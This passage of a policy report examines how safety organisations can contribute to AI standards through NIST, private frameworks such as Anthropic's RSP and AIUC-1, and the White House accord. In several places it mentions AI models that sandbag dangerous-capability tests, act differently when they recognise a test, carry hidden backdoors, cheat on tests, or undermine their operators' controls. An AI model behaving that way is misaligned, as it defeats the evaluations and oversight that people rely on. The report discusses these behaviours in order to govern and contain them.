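This could change, as it did for the voluntary code on the security of internet-connected consumer products that the government published in 2018. The government later made three of that code's thirteen guidelines compulsory under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, including a ban on universal default passwords. In its response to the AI consultation, techUK, the technology industry's trade association, attributed the change to companies' failure to follow the voluntary version, and asked the government to be clearer about how it would decide whether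 to regulate. Companies evidently read voluntary codes as possible drafts of laws, which gives contributors a reason to take the wording seriously too.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as a way to support the EU AI Act's cyber security requirements. But the standard that the Commission requested on that subject is prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC are writing. Following EN 304 223 brings no presumption of conformity unless the Commission also cites it.

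The two approaches also differ on risk. The British text tells operators to choose controls by considering, among other things, cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A hospital, for example, might tolerate a risk that its patients wouldn't. The same focus on the organisation's own risk tolerance made ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act.

### Severe risks and the AI Security Institute

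The Code applies to the most advanced models, but DSIT limited it to attacks on AI systems. It excludes wider safety issues and cyber attacks that people carry out with AI. DSIT replaced "safety" with "security" in one provision to make this scope clearer. Half of those who answered the question about additional principles or provisions wanted some, and many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety, none of which DSIT took forward.

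Some of the security measures would still help against severe risks. Developers have to protect confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and may give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs. Restricting access limits the damage whether an attacker takes over the system or it misbehaves by itself. But the weights only need "proportionate" protection, whereas the EU's Code of Practice describes the attackers that a company must plan for, including their budget. The British Code doesn't require anyone to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or evade human control, or to set a level of capability at which development should stop.

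The AI Security Institute, a part of DSIT that the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is responsible for these subjects. It tests advanced models, including before release, and studies catastrophic risks, cyber misuse and systems that act autonomously and evade oversight. Its documented role in standards is indirect. DSIT's response says the institute will develop safety tools and "best practice approaches" that others can agree on, but doesn't give it the job of drafting standards. ETSI's account of who contributed to EN 304 223 names the NCSC and DSIT but not the institute, though its staff could have contributed through DSIT.

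Someone therefore still has to turn the institute's test methods into clauses, and an independent organisation could do this without waiting for a frontier AI bill. One option is to propose clauses for ISO/IEC TS 25568, an international document on addressing the risks of generative AI, which ART/1 follows. BSI lists its drafting stage as beginning in June 2026, so there may still be room for new text. The document is guidance, however, so it will mostly contain recommendations.

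## Contributing to American standards and frameworks

In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use these organisations' consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. NIST does research, brings experts together and publishes voluntary guidance, but it can't impose a standard on an industry. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of NIST slides from March 2026, describes government bodies as one group of stakeholders among many.

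An independent organisation can offer its text to NIST or to a private standards committee. NIST doesn't need a vote to accept a good paragraph, and neither does a new administration that wants to remove it. A committee takes longer and expects its members to pay fees and attend meetings, but a president can't edit the standards it adopts.

### NIST's framework

The best-known American document on AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers setting policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers identifying risks in context, "Measure" covers testing, and "Manage" covers the decisions that follow. The company behind the hospital's triage system, for instance, would identify the system's worst error (missing an urgent message), measure how often it happens, and then decide whether to release the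 system.

NIST took a lot of outside advice on the framework, but no recognised standards body approved it, so it isn't a consensus standard. The 1995 Act's preference for consensus standards doesn't cover it, and an auditor can't fail a company for breaking it. The framework has spread mainly through other documents. NIST says some standards refer to it explicitly, and has published tables that match it with other frameworks.

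NIST also writes "profiles", which apply the framework to one technology or sector. It published one on generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026 it released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Outsiders can write profiles too, as a group at Berkeley did.

### Commenting on drafts

The easiest way to contribute is to email NIST comments on a draft. Commenters don't have to be American. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, for example, Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on a NIST draft on behalf of GovAI, a non-profit research centre in Oxford.

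NIST's instructions for commenting on its July 2026 draft on AI documentation are a good guide to which comments it finds useful. It welcomes replacement text, numbers the draft's lines, and offers an optional template for comments. It also asks commenters to disclose any help from AI assistants and to supply insights that an assistant couldn't easily produce. Comments become part of the public record, so outsiders can later compare them with the final text, which they can't do with JTC 21's drafts.

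NIST receives far more comments on some AI topics than on others. It received 57 on its 2024 draft plan for engaging with AI standards abroad, but about 400 replies when it asked about the security of AI agents, according to NIST (2026). A careful comment may therefore get more attention if it addresses a less popular topic.

An organisation can also host a listening session, where people give NIST feedback in conversation. This suits a small safety organisation well. It could invite ten researchers who would never write a formal comment, and bring proposed wording based on their work.

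### The consortium

NIST also runs a research consortium, which began in January 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and had more than 290 member organisations by March 2026. To join, an organisation sends a letter of interest and signs a research agreement with NIST. NIST selects members on a first-come, first-served basis and doesn't promise to use what they provide.

In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and told prospective members that it expected activity to resume "in earnest" in August. One of the six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security, so FedScoop was only partly right to see the new emphasis on developing AI as part of a trend away from safety. By October there was also a "Task Group 8" on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This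 group would probably suit a researcher who works on keeping AI under control.

### The zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to write "zero drafts". A zero draft is a nearly complete proposal for a standard, which NIST writes with outside help and then gives to a standards body. The project is supposed to make standards faster and to bring in people who don't usually sit on committees. NIST describes the steps as follows:

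1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones matter most.
2. It publishes a short paper or outline for each topic it chooses.
3. It collects comments and writes a full draft.
4. It revises the draft after further comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

Britain's DSIT did something similar when it wrote its cyber security code and took it to ETSI. NIST picked two of the four topics it had offered: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluation.

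The first full draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) appeared in July 2026. It recommends how a company should organise its documentation and provides templates for the documents the company publishes. The templates contain the draft's requirements, so an assessor can check a finished document against them. According to the foreword, "shall" has no regulatory intent in the draft.

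The company that sells the triage system may not know the training cut-off of the language model it bought. The templates could help by requiring model developers to publish this date, and a contributor could propose that requirement in one sentence.

NIST originally considered covering whole AI systems as well. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American civil liberties organisation, asked for stronger guidance on them. The July draft nevertheless covers only datasets and models, and defines a model as its architecture and parameters. This leaves out, for example, a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers, which is a serious gap for safety because such filters can matter as much as the model itself.

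Amironesei and Dunietz explain that there is too little literature on documenting whole systems to base a standard on. They also couldn't find a principled reason to include some components and exclude others, and asked reviewers for one. An organisation that had worked out which components to include, and why, would have been much more persuasive than one that only restated the problem.

Comments closed on 16 September 2026, though NIST may still use late ones in future work on the subject. After the final revision, the draft goes to INCITS/AI, the American mirror committee for SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a new project and SC 42 accepts it, NIST says it will be "just one voice among many". NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had made the point more strongly, promising that the agency would have no more influence than a typical contributor, but NIST now expects to "contribute heavily".

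The process hasn't been especially quick so far. NIST took sixteen months from announcing the project to publishing one full draft. If SC 42 started work in early 2027 and took the 18 to 36 months that the ITU gives as a common development time, the standard would appear between mid-2028 and early 2030. But the committee would at least start from a text that many people had already criticised.

The second zero draft, on testing, was still an outline when NIST last updated its project page in July 2026. It will give a general framework for testing but won't prescribe methods, and organisations will define their own requirements. A rule that developers must set a pass mark before testing might fit in the draft, but a specific pass mark wouldn't.

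### The American mirror committee

INCITS/AI is part of INCITS, a private organisation accredited by ANSI and run by a technology trade association. American organisations can join for an annual fee. Each member has one vote, which it can lose by repeatedly missing meetings or ballots. A British organisation would normally go through BSI instead.

The fee is probably a smaller obstacle than the time, so a small organisation should choose one or two documents and ignore the rest.

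Contributors could start with the SC 42 projects that NIST contributes to. These include a series on testing AI, with two parts on red teaming, and the document on the risks of generative AI that BSI's committee also follows. NIST also provides an editor for a standard on how to record AI incidents. Editors are useful contacts because they turn a group's decisions into text.

A new project needs support from several countries, some of which have to supply experts. A safety organisation with contacts in Britain, Japan and Canada could help an American proposal a great deal by persuading people there before the vote. Contributors can also stop bad projects. In its slides, NIST suggests forming coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work".

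### The Berkeley profile

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance to companies that develop large general-purpose models, organized under the numbered subcategories of NIST's framework. Its eight authors, six of whom worked at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, wrote it without waiting for NIST or a committee. The profile can also complement ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risks, and a companion document matches it with other standards and laws, including the AI Act.

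The subcategories are very general. Map 1.5, for example, covers deciding and recording how much risk an organisation will tolerate, so a reckless company could satisfy it by recording a high tolerance. Barrett and colleagues add that the thresholds should prevent unacceptable risks. They support this by quoting NIST's own framework, under which development "should cease in a safe manner" when, for instance, catastrophic risks are present. This is a clever way to write guidance, because a company that has already endorsed the framework can't easily dismiss the guidance's demanding parts as foreign to it.

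The profile gives priority to nine steps, as a minimum for anyone who uses it:

1. Review the other steps before each major decision to develop or release a model.
2. Take responsibility for risks that your organisation is much better placed to assess or reduce than others in the supply chain.
3. Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks.
4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects, such as help with weapons or harm to fundamental rights.
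5. Work out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example because many systems built on it fail in the same way.
6. Have testers attack the model and look for dangerous capabilities.
7. Keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.
8. Use suitable controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and staged release.
9. Tell the people affected, customers, regulators and others about the risks.

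The seventh step would be hard to include in a European harmonised standard, because the Commission wants reproducible tests. But it covers some of the problems that safety researchers worry about most. For example, if a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a developer can record that risk and watch for signs of it long before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

The first version appeared in 2023. The January 2025 revision added material on models that deliberately underperform in tests for dangerous capabilities, on models' awareness of their situation, and on hidden backdoors that may be impossible to remove. It also included actions and resources from NIST's profile on generative AI. A separate document applies the guidance to new models. Guidance on AI agents was left for a future version.

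The profile lists what it borrowed from NIST, but its own influence on NIST is much harder to establish because both draw on the same research and many other people make similar recommendations. The AI Standards Lab planned to convert parts of the profile for JTC 21, so at least one group of drafters found it usable, but the plan doesn't show that any of the text reached a standard.

A university document has no official status, so fewer companies will feel they have to follow it, but the government can't tell Berkeley to delete parts of it.

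### What changed after 2025

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST is now preparing the revision, according to its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) page. The White House could order this change without a vote, whereas a European government that wanted to remove a subject from a JTC 21 standard would need to persuade the working group, or enough other countries, to agree.

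The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that had written guidance on the risks of advanced models, also has a new mission. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted its evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick promised that existing standards would no longer limit innovators, ExecutiveGov reported, although the institute's guidance had always been voluntary.

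In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. According to NIST's page of the same name, the centre tests American and foreign models, makes voluntary agreements with developers, writes guidelines, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. A contributor who wants American support for a strict clause in an international standard may therefore find that the centre opposes it.

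The main casualty so far seems to be NIST AI 800-1, the institute's guidance on preventing people from misusing powerful models. NIST published drafts in July 2024 and January 2025, and accepted comments on the second until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later events and still gives the status as "in consultation". The old institute's *Guidelines* page (2024), which NIST last updated three days before President Trump took office, also lists nothing after the second draft. NIST's March 2026 list of the centre's guidelines includes 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1.

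The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. Even if it did, the Alliance has improved only an unfinished document.

The work needn't be lost, though. American copyright law doesn't protect what federal employees write as part of their jobs, so anybody could take practices from the draft and propose them to a standards committee. The best argument for the zero drafts is also that the work can survive, because the White House can't withdraw a text once SC 42 has taken it over, though it can still influence the American position on it.

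| Document | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Managing AI risks in any organisation | Revision in progress |
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Comments on second draft closed in March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Comments on first draft closed in March 2026 |
| AI 300-1, the first zero draft | Documenting models and datasets | Comments on first draft closed in September 2026 |
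| Second zero draft | Testing and evaluation | Outline |

AI 800-2 is the obvious place for research on benchmark leakage because it covers how to make test results valid and reproducible. The centre has also published research on how AI agents cheat in tests.

### Agents, incidents and secret tests

New subjects can gain support under the new priorities. In February 2026, for example, the centre launched a programme on standards for AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three kinds of work: supporting industry's standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents.

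The announcement is mostly about getting people to adopt agents, but the request for information that drew about 400 replies also included questions about how to constrain and monitor what agents can access. People who study how to keep AI under human control have worked on these questions for years. They may have more success with NIST if they describe their work as security, which is accurate enough.

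In October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices cover agents that, without instructions, undermine their operators' controls. Under the practices, companies should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm the agents are contained before letting them resume, and notify the government. Members of the consortium's Task Group 8 commented on the text. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May, so a contributor with useful advice could see the result within five months.

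The centre is fragile. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more money and attention.

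In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. If Congress passed it, the centre would be harder to abolish, but the law would do less to protect any particular document the centre writes.

Outsiders can't contribute to every test the government uses. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and NIST's role is consultative. Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access. Independent researchers won't be able to check whether the threshold makes sense or whether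 a model can recognise the test, though there are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a detailed test of cyber capabilities could help attackers.

### How state laws give the documents weight

Some state laws give companies a legal reason to care about these voluntary documents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with the most computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

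This doesn't oblige a company to follow any particular standard. It could probably write that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and adopted very little of it. But SB 53 also requires the company to comply with its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes that it will test every model according to a certain NIST guideline, that voluntary guideline could become enforceable against it. A contributor may therefore achieve more by adding a measure to a guideline that companies like to cite than by adding a stricter one to a guideline they ignore.

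Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies a defence against liability for violations they discover through an internal review. A company must show that it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's profile on generative AI, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and followed the latest NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

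Texas's law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so the state can keep up with the technology without amending the law. But when NIST deletes a paragraph from the profile, a company in Texas no longer has to follow that paragraph to qualify for the defence, even though Texas legislators haven't voted on the change.

California's legislators have also considered independent checks. The original 2025 text of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors. Such schemes would create demand for precise standards, because auditors need criteria that a company can fail. NIST's framework has few such criteria. The templates in the first zero draft would suit an auditor better, but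 they would only help to establish whether a company had documented its model properly, which does not show that the model is safe.

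## Choosing between public and private standards

Auditors can use private standards instead of waiting for criteria from NIST or a legislature. In 2025 an insurance start-up launched a standard for AI agents, and it now certifies companies against that standard. The largest AI developers write their own safety policies, and in September 2026 six companies agreed at the White House to set standards together. A contributor to a private document like these may have to persuade only one person, but that person can also remove the contribution later.

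### Six differences

The table compares the two kinds of standard in their usual form, though most entries have exceptions.

| | Public standards | Private standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write | Experts appointed to a committee; anyone who answers a consultation | Whoever the owner employs or invites |
| Speed | Nineteen months for EN 304 223, over three years for EN 18286 | Weeks or months |
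| Who can change the text | The committee and its voters, or the authority that issued it | The owner |
| Public access | Drafts often confidential, finished text often for sale | Often free |
| Legal effect | Can bring a presumption of conformity or a defence | None, unless a contract or law adds it |
| On breach | The company loses the legal benefit and has to prove compliance in another way | A certifier can refuse a certificate; a company that breaks its own policy mostly faces criticism |

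Anyone could respond to the British government's consultation on its cyber security code. By contrast, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm to audit against AIUC-1, a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed the start-up's standard. The consortium probably represents the companies that buy AI agents better than it represents the people those agents affect.

But some owners of private standards do consult the public. The AICPA, the American accountants' association, controls the criteria for SOC 2, a widely used report on a supplier's security controls. It is taking public comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. Public authorities can also be secretive. The White House kept its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models private, which annoyed smaller AI companies,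 according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

Private owners can work much faster. Anthropic lists four versions of its safety policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. It publishes marked-up comparisons for the last three, so outsiders can see each change, but they can't vote against it. NIST's framework is almost as exposed to a single decision-maker, since the White House could order NIST to delete subjects from it. Only a text that a standards committee has adopted is well protected against this.

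Private standards are often easier to access, because companies that publish safety policies want people to read them. Anthropic's policy, unlike JTC 21's drafts, is free for anyone to read.

Public standards have a legal advantage, because EN 18286 brings a presumption of conformity that an AIUC-1 certificate cannot. A company that departs from EN 18286 still has to convince the authorities that it complies, while a developer that departs from its own policy normally faces only criticism. California is an exception, because SB 53 makes the largest developers follow the safety frameworks they publish.

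### Developers' safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became good enough at biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. The policy described the safeguards for the next levels of capability in detail but left those for higher levels largely undefined.

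The company controls the policy and applies it to its own models, so the best evidence that the policy is used is what the company built because of it. Anthropic (2026) says its policy helped push it to develop classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. It activated this level of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, but outsiders can at least test the classifiers by trying to get past them.

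OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some developers added similar classifiers. California, New York and the EU later turned the idea into public rules, and a safety framework is now the first commitment in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped to inform these rules. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an otherwise critical post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives it similar credit. Legislators might have thought of the idea anyway, but Anthropic had its framework almost two years before the Code appeared, so companies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

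Outsiders have no formal right to comment on these frameworks, but they can publish research that a company's staff read, test its models, or criticise it publicly. The current RSP gives some outsiders another way to contribute, because it requires outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports in certain circumstances, although Anthropic appoints those experts.

### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

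Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities and setting risk thresholds. Its members fund it and supply much of the expertise. The reports aren't binding on members. They also partly describe what members already do, so a company whose practice matches a report may not have changed anything because of it.

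The reports can still help people who write public standards. A drafter in JTC 21, for example, could cite one as evidence that leading companies already accept a measure. An outsider who wants to change a report has to persuade the Forum's staff or somebody at a member company. A measure that one large member strongly dislikes probably won't be included.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, is best known for benchmarks of computing speed. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades them from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Outside experts can join its working groups, so MLCommons is the private forum that most resembles a standards committee.

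MLCommons has published grades for well-known models, but these don't show that a developer has ever delayed or changed a model because of its grade. The benchmark also covers a fairly narrow subject. If the language model inside the hospital's triage system got a good grade, that would mean the model rarely gives harmful answers to the kind of prompt the benchmark tests, but the hospital would still not know how many urgent messages the system misses.

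### AIUC-1, a certifier's standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and effects on society. To get a certificate, a vendor lets an auditor examine its code, settings and logs. AIUC also attacks the agent with thousands of prompts. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year.

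Most public information about who uses AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell something connected with it. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for auditors, called AIUC-1 "the world's reference standard" when it announced its own certificate in May. According to the same announcement, Fieldguide's software supports AIUC-1 audits, so the company benefits from demand for them. Six months later, the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) described itself as one of only a few firms accredited to assess agents against the standard. Sensiba had qualified by auditing Cresta, a customer service platform, while AIUC watched. These announcements name real customers, but they are weak evidence that the standard has been adopted worldwide.

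The AICPA's decision to work with AIUC is better evidence than the vendors' announcements that AIUC-1 is gaining acceptance. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the partnership in October. The joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, so accountants may start to recommend AIUC-1 to clients who already buy SOC 2 reports. Neither the partnership nor the announcements show whether certified agents cause less harm than uncertified ones.

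*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, describes several weaknesses in the AIUC-1 standard. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which part of its product to certify. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Vendors can meet some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone. Most importantly, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated.

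AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if certified agents caused losses. This is a real incentive that ordinary certifiers don't have, but it works only for losses that lead to a claim. If a certified triage agent delayed a patient's treatment and the patient never found out, AIUC would pay nothing. Insurance also gives a certifier little reason to care about disasters whose losses far exceed the policy's limit.

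A contributor may not need a place in AIUC's consortium to influence AIUC-1. Schellman says that AIUC-1 puts ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and two public catalogues of attacks into practice, so a measure added to NIST's framework may later appear in a private certificate.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

The RSP also shows how easily the owner of a private standard can withdraw a promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied levels of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pause or delay training more advanced models if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this requirement. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

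Anthropic's own announcement gives three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.
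- **Politics.** Governments have moved slowly on AI safety and put more weight on competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A report from the research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and calls it "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

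The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete version of some reports, but in February none of Anthropic's models was capable enough to require such a review.

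Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing a model and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He also thinks the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to think the policy was binding.

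The defence is accurate, but it is also a good argument against relying on private standards. A pause is most damaging to a company when its competitors are close behind, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to use its right to revise. Researchers who had spent years improving the old thresholds could only complain about the revision.

A public rule that applied to every developer would at least have weakened the competitive argument. But legislators copied the published framework into public rules without the pause and, as in the EU's Code, left companies to set their own limits.

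### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker still. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The document is one page long and describes four layers of control:

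1. Controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and for unintended hacking, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, and it doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the companies "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, and that they use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation,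 so implementing the four layers would not be a requirement.

The accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, tests a narrow part of them and then issues a favourable report. This could count as an independent assessment under the accord. Desai is right about this gap, although she runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, including those for AIUC-1, and would profit from stricter rules on who may audit.

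David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defended the accord by saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. His proposal would address the risk that a board ignores an excellent report, which better audit criteria can't prevent.

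On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees "will aim" to review compliance by the same date. If the companies meet these dates, they will have gone from a one-page accord to minimum standards in four months. But these are internal standards, and the companies haven't promised to consult anybody about them.

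Joint standard-setting also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A recognised standards body would be a safer place for this work, because competitors are harder to accuse of collusion when outsiders take part and can appeal.

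### Which kind has more influence?

Most of the evidence suggests that private standards have more influence than public ones on what the leading developers do today, although people who work on public standards often claim the opposite. Anthropic's classifiers came from its own policy, and its competitors adopted frameworks without any law requiring them to. Formal standards have had little chance to influence developers, because EN 18286 is so new and no harmonised standard covers general-purpose models yet.

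The comparison changes if the EU's Code counts as public, which is reasonable because a public authority organised it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer the AI Office's questions about their security incidents, and the Code gives officials a detailed list of what to ask about. Public and private influence are difficult to separate here because the Code's central idea came from the companies.

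Public standards do much more than private ones to determine what regulators can demand later. An inspector can't enforce a commitment that a company has deleted from its own policy. Even California's SB 53 may not make the commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) enforceable, because Anthropic says it meets such laws through documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A researcher who gets a measure into the RSP therefore can't assume that it is also in the text California would enforce.

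More laws may soon need criteria for audits. Illinois requires safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Without a suitable public standard to refer to, regulators may end up accepting a private one such as AIUC-1.

So far, the evidence for this later influence comes from legal rules, not results. The AI Act's first high-risk duties apply from December 2027, so no inspector has yet had to accept an AI system because the company followed a harmonised standard, or caught a company that didn't.

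### Where to start

A private forum is the better place to start when a measure is new and only developers can try it. One example is the disguised test, which is meant to catch models that behave more carefully when they recognise a test. A committee would struggle to set a pass mark for it, but a developer could soon run it on a model with its safeguards removed and measure how often it gives a false alarm. The results would help a later committee decide whether the method is settled enough to require. Contributors should get permission to publish their results before they start, because otherwise the company may never release them.

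Speed can be another reason to choose private standards. The six companies need minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, and no committee can produce a text by then. An organisation that already has a good clause on containing agents during tests should send it to people at those companies now.

A contributor should start in a public forum when a measure is well established but costly, especially if a company that adopts it alone would fall behind its competitors. The clearest case is delaying a release until the safeguards are ready, and Anthropic's rewrite shows why a voluntary promise isn't enough. Public forums are also better when the people at risk aren't the customers. Patients don't buy triage systems, for example, so a certifier that depends on vendors and hospitals has less reason to consider patients' interests. A proposal also has to arrive before an enquiry closes,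 or before the AI Office finishes its review of the Code.

Most small organisations should probably publish their text openly first, then offer it for use in both public and private standards. RAND did roughly this with its 2024 report on protecting AI models. Anthropic used the highest of the report's five security levels to explain the rewrite of its safety policy, and the attackers companies should plan for under the EU's Code closely match those at the third level. RAND didn't have to choose between the two, and it will still have its own text if either document changes.

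The AI Standards Lab's public-domain catalogue works the same way. Open publication also protects a contributor against a private owner who asks for exclusive rights to the text. But a committee member still has to submit the text and answer objections.

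## Who does the work, who pays and who gets credit

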